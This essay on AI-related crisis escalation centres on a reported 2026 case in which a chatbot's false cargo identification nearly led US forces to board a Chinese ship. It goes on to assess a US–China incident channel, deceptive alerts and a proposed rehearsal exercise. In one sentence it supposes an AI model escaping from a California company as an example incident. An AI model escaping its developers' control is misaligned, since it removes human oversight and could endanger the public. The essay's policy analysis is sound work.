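In late September The Intercept, an American news site, published *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which attributes the story to CNN. CNN's original report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), appeared on 18 September, less than a week before Xi arrived in Washington.

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* cites two CNN sources who said armed personnel were planning to board and two others who said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials called the operation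 off after finding that an analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

Accounts differ slightly on who found the mistake. An AFP story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), credits "officials", while The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at a special operations command. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment.

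*"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a blog post, gives the fullest retelling. In this version, the analyst, at the special operations headquarters for the Pacific in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. The post deserves caution because it summarises someone else's reporting. Its headline also claims that the Americans almost "struck" the ship, when the reported plan was to board it.

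All these accounts rely on CNN's anonymous sources, so their number adds nothing to the evidence. The military quite likely did prepare to board the ship because of a false report, since several people described different parts of the operation. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is much weaker, because it was one source's opinion and assumes that Beijing would have answered a boarding with force. Biddle goes further, suggesting that the incident could have led to human extinction.

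### How the incident compares with the exercises

The designers of the exercises had mostly expected an AI weapon to fire when it shouldn't, usually near Taiwan or in the South China Sea. The difficulty in their scenarios was persuading the other side that nobody had ordered it to fire. In this incident, an analyst was using the AI, no machine controlled a weapon, and the ship was in the Middle East during a war with another country.

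Sisson's model of an AI crisis fits better. In that model, the crisis starts with a technical failure, and the danger comes from how a military responds. If American troops had boarded the ship, they would have acted deliberately and on orders. By the usual definitions, any resulting conflict would have been inadvertent rather than accidental escalation, even though a software error led to it.

The promises of human control that the leaders made in Lima and Shenzhen would not have prevented the boarding, because people asked the question, passed on the answer, planned the operation and would have carried it out.

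The incident also qualifies the Institute for Security and Technology's finding that people tend to discount advice from AI, because they can only do that if they know the advice came from AI. If the blog's account is right, officers saw what looked like an ordinary intelligence report and had no reason to be more suspicious of it. A label stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have led someone to check the manifest before the aircraft took off.

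The new channel would probably not have helped before the planned boarding. The Americans believed the report, so they did not know they had an AI incident. They would not have asked Beijing about the cargo either, because a guilty crew could then have thrown it overboard. A check inside the American military prevented the boarding, but it came late.

The channel could have been valuable after a boarding. Washington would have needed to tell Beijing quickly that it had made a mistake, that the troops were leaving and that no wider campaign against Chinese shipping had begun. Washington would have been easier to believe in one respect than the weapon's owner in the Green-Land and Blue-Land role-play, because the troops would have found no nuclear components and a government has little reason to search a ship it knows is harmless.

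But Beijing might have suspected intimidation. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a weeks-long stand-off, inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none, and Washington refused to apologise. Chinese officials who remember that episode could well have thought the chatbot was just a new pretext. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI.

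Nobody has reported that the ship led to the channel. CNN published its story about two days before Bessent met He Lifeng, which is suggestive, but the Americans had presumably prepared their proposal earlier. The case does raise the awkward question of whether the definition of an incident should include near misses. No American boarded the ship, so Washington had no harm to explain and a strong motive to keep quiet. Airlines learn a great deal from reports of near misses, but they are not trying to deter one another. A government that reported every near miss would show its rival how often its forces make mistakes.

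### Silence and deception

The best-known objection to crisis lines with China is that nobody picks up, as Lloyd Austin found during the balloon crisis of 2023. Better equipment can solve part of this problem. A written message reaches the other side even if no senior person wants to talk, and it gives officials time to consult before they reply. Regular tests also help. American and Soviet operators tested the Moscow hotline every hour, so each side would quickly know if the line had failed. If a channel has worked every day for a year, a sender who gets no reply in a crisis can at least infer that the other side has chosen not to answer.

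Equipment can't change the choice, however. Michael Swaine attributed it to Beijing's view that crisis management gives permission for the American behaviour that causes crises. This objection is weak when an AI model escapes from a company in California, because American patrols off China's coast didn't cause the escape, but it is much stronger when an American drone collides with a Chinese ship near Taiwan. The channel may therefore work best for civilian incidents and worst for the military ones that most worried the exercises' designers.

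A second objection is that a government could use the channel to lie. It might report a malfunction to cover an attack, or send a false alert to see how the other side's forces react. A sensible receiver would treat an alert as an unverified claim and keep its defences ready while it checked. This would limit the harm from a false alert, although an attacker could still gain an hour while the receiver hesitated.

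Frequent use might make alerts more credible. Suppose an honest government's alerts prove accurate 95% of the time and a dishonest one's 80%. If the receiver starts with even odds, ten accurate alerts in a row multiply the odds of honesty by

(0.95 / 0.80)¹⁰ ≈ 5.6

and raise the probability from 50% to about 85%. The calculation assumes that a liar lies often. A patient liar would report small accidents truthfully for years and save the lie for the one occasion when it mattered, so its record would look exactly like an honest government's. This is Yoder's problem of the rising state that behaves well while it is weak. The habit of talking that Kelly and colleagues recommend should make messages faster and easier to understand, but it is less likely to settle whether a message about a dead pilot is true.

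Evidence that the receiver can check would be more convincing. An alert could include a prediction, for instance that a drone will continue on the same heading at the same speed until its fuel runs out in 40 minutes. The receiver could confirm this by radar within minutes, and an attacker would have to give up surprise to make the prediction come true.

### Rehearsing the line

Before the channel existed, CSET and Sun Chenghao called for exercises between rivals. The channel would be a good subject for one. American and Chinese teams could sit in separate rooms and communicate only through the proposed message form.

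The Chinese ship would make a good scenario. The American team receives an intelligence report and decides to board. After troops are on deck and a Chinese sailor has been injured, the team learns from an inject that a chatbot wrote the report's crucial paragraph. It has ten minutes to write an alert. The Chinese team, which knows only that armed men have seized a ship, reads the alert and writes down what it thinks has happened, how likely it thinks the explanation is and what it would do next.

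Comparing the two sets of notes would show whether the form left out something important. The organisers could repeat the exercise with other teams, giving half only an alert and the other half an alert with the original manifest, to see whether the evidence changed the Chinese response. They could also tell the Chinese team not to answer. The Americans would then have to decide what the silence meant, and whether to leave the troops on the ship while they waited.
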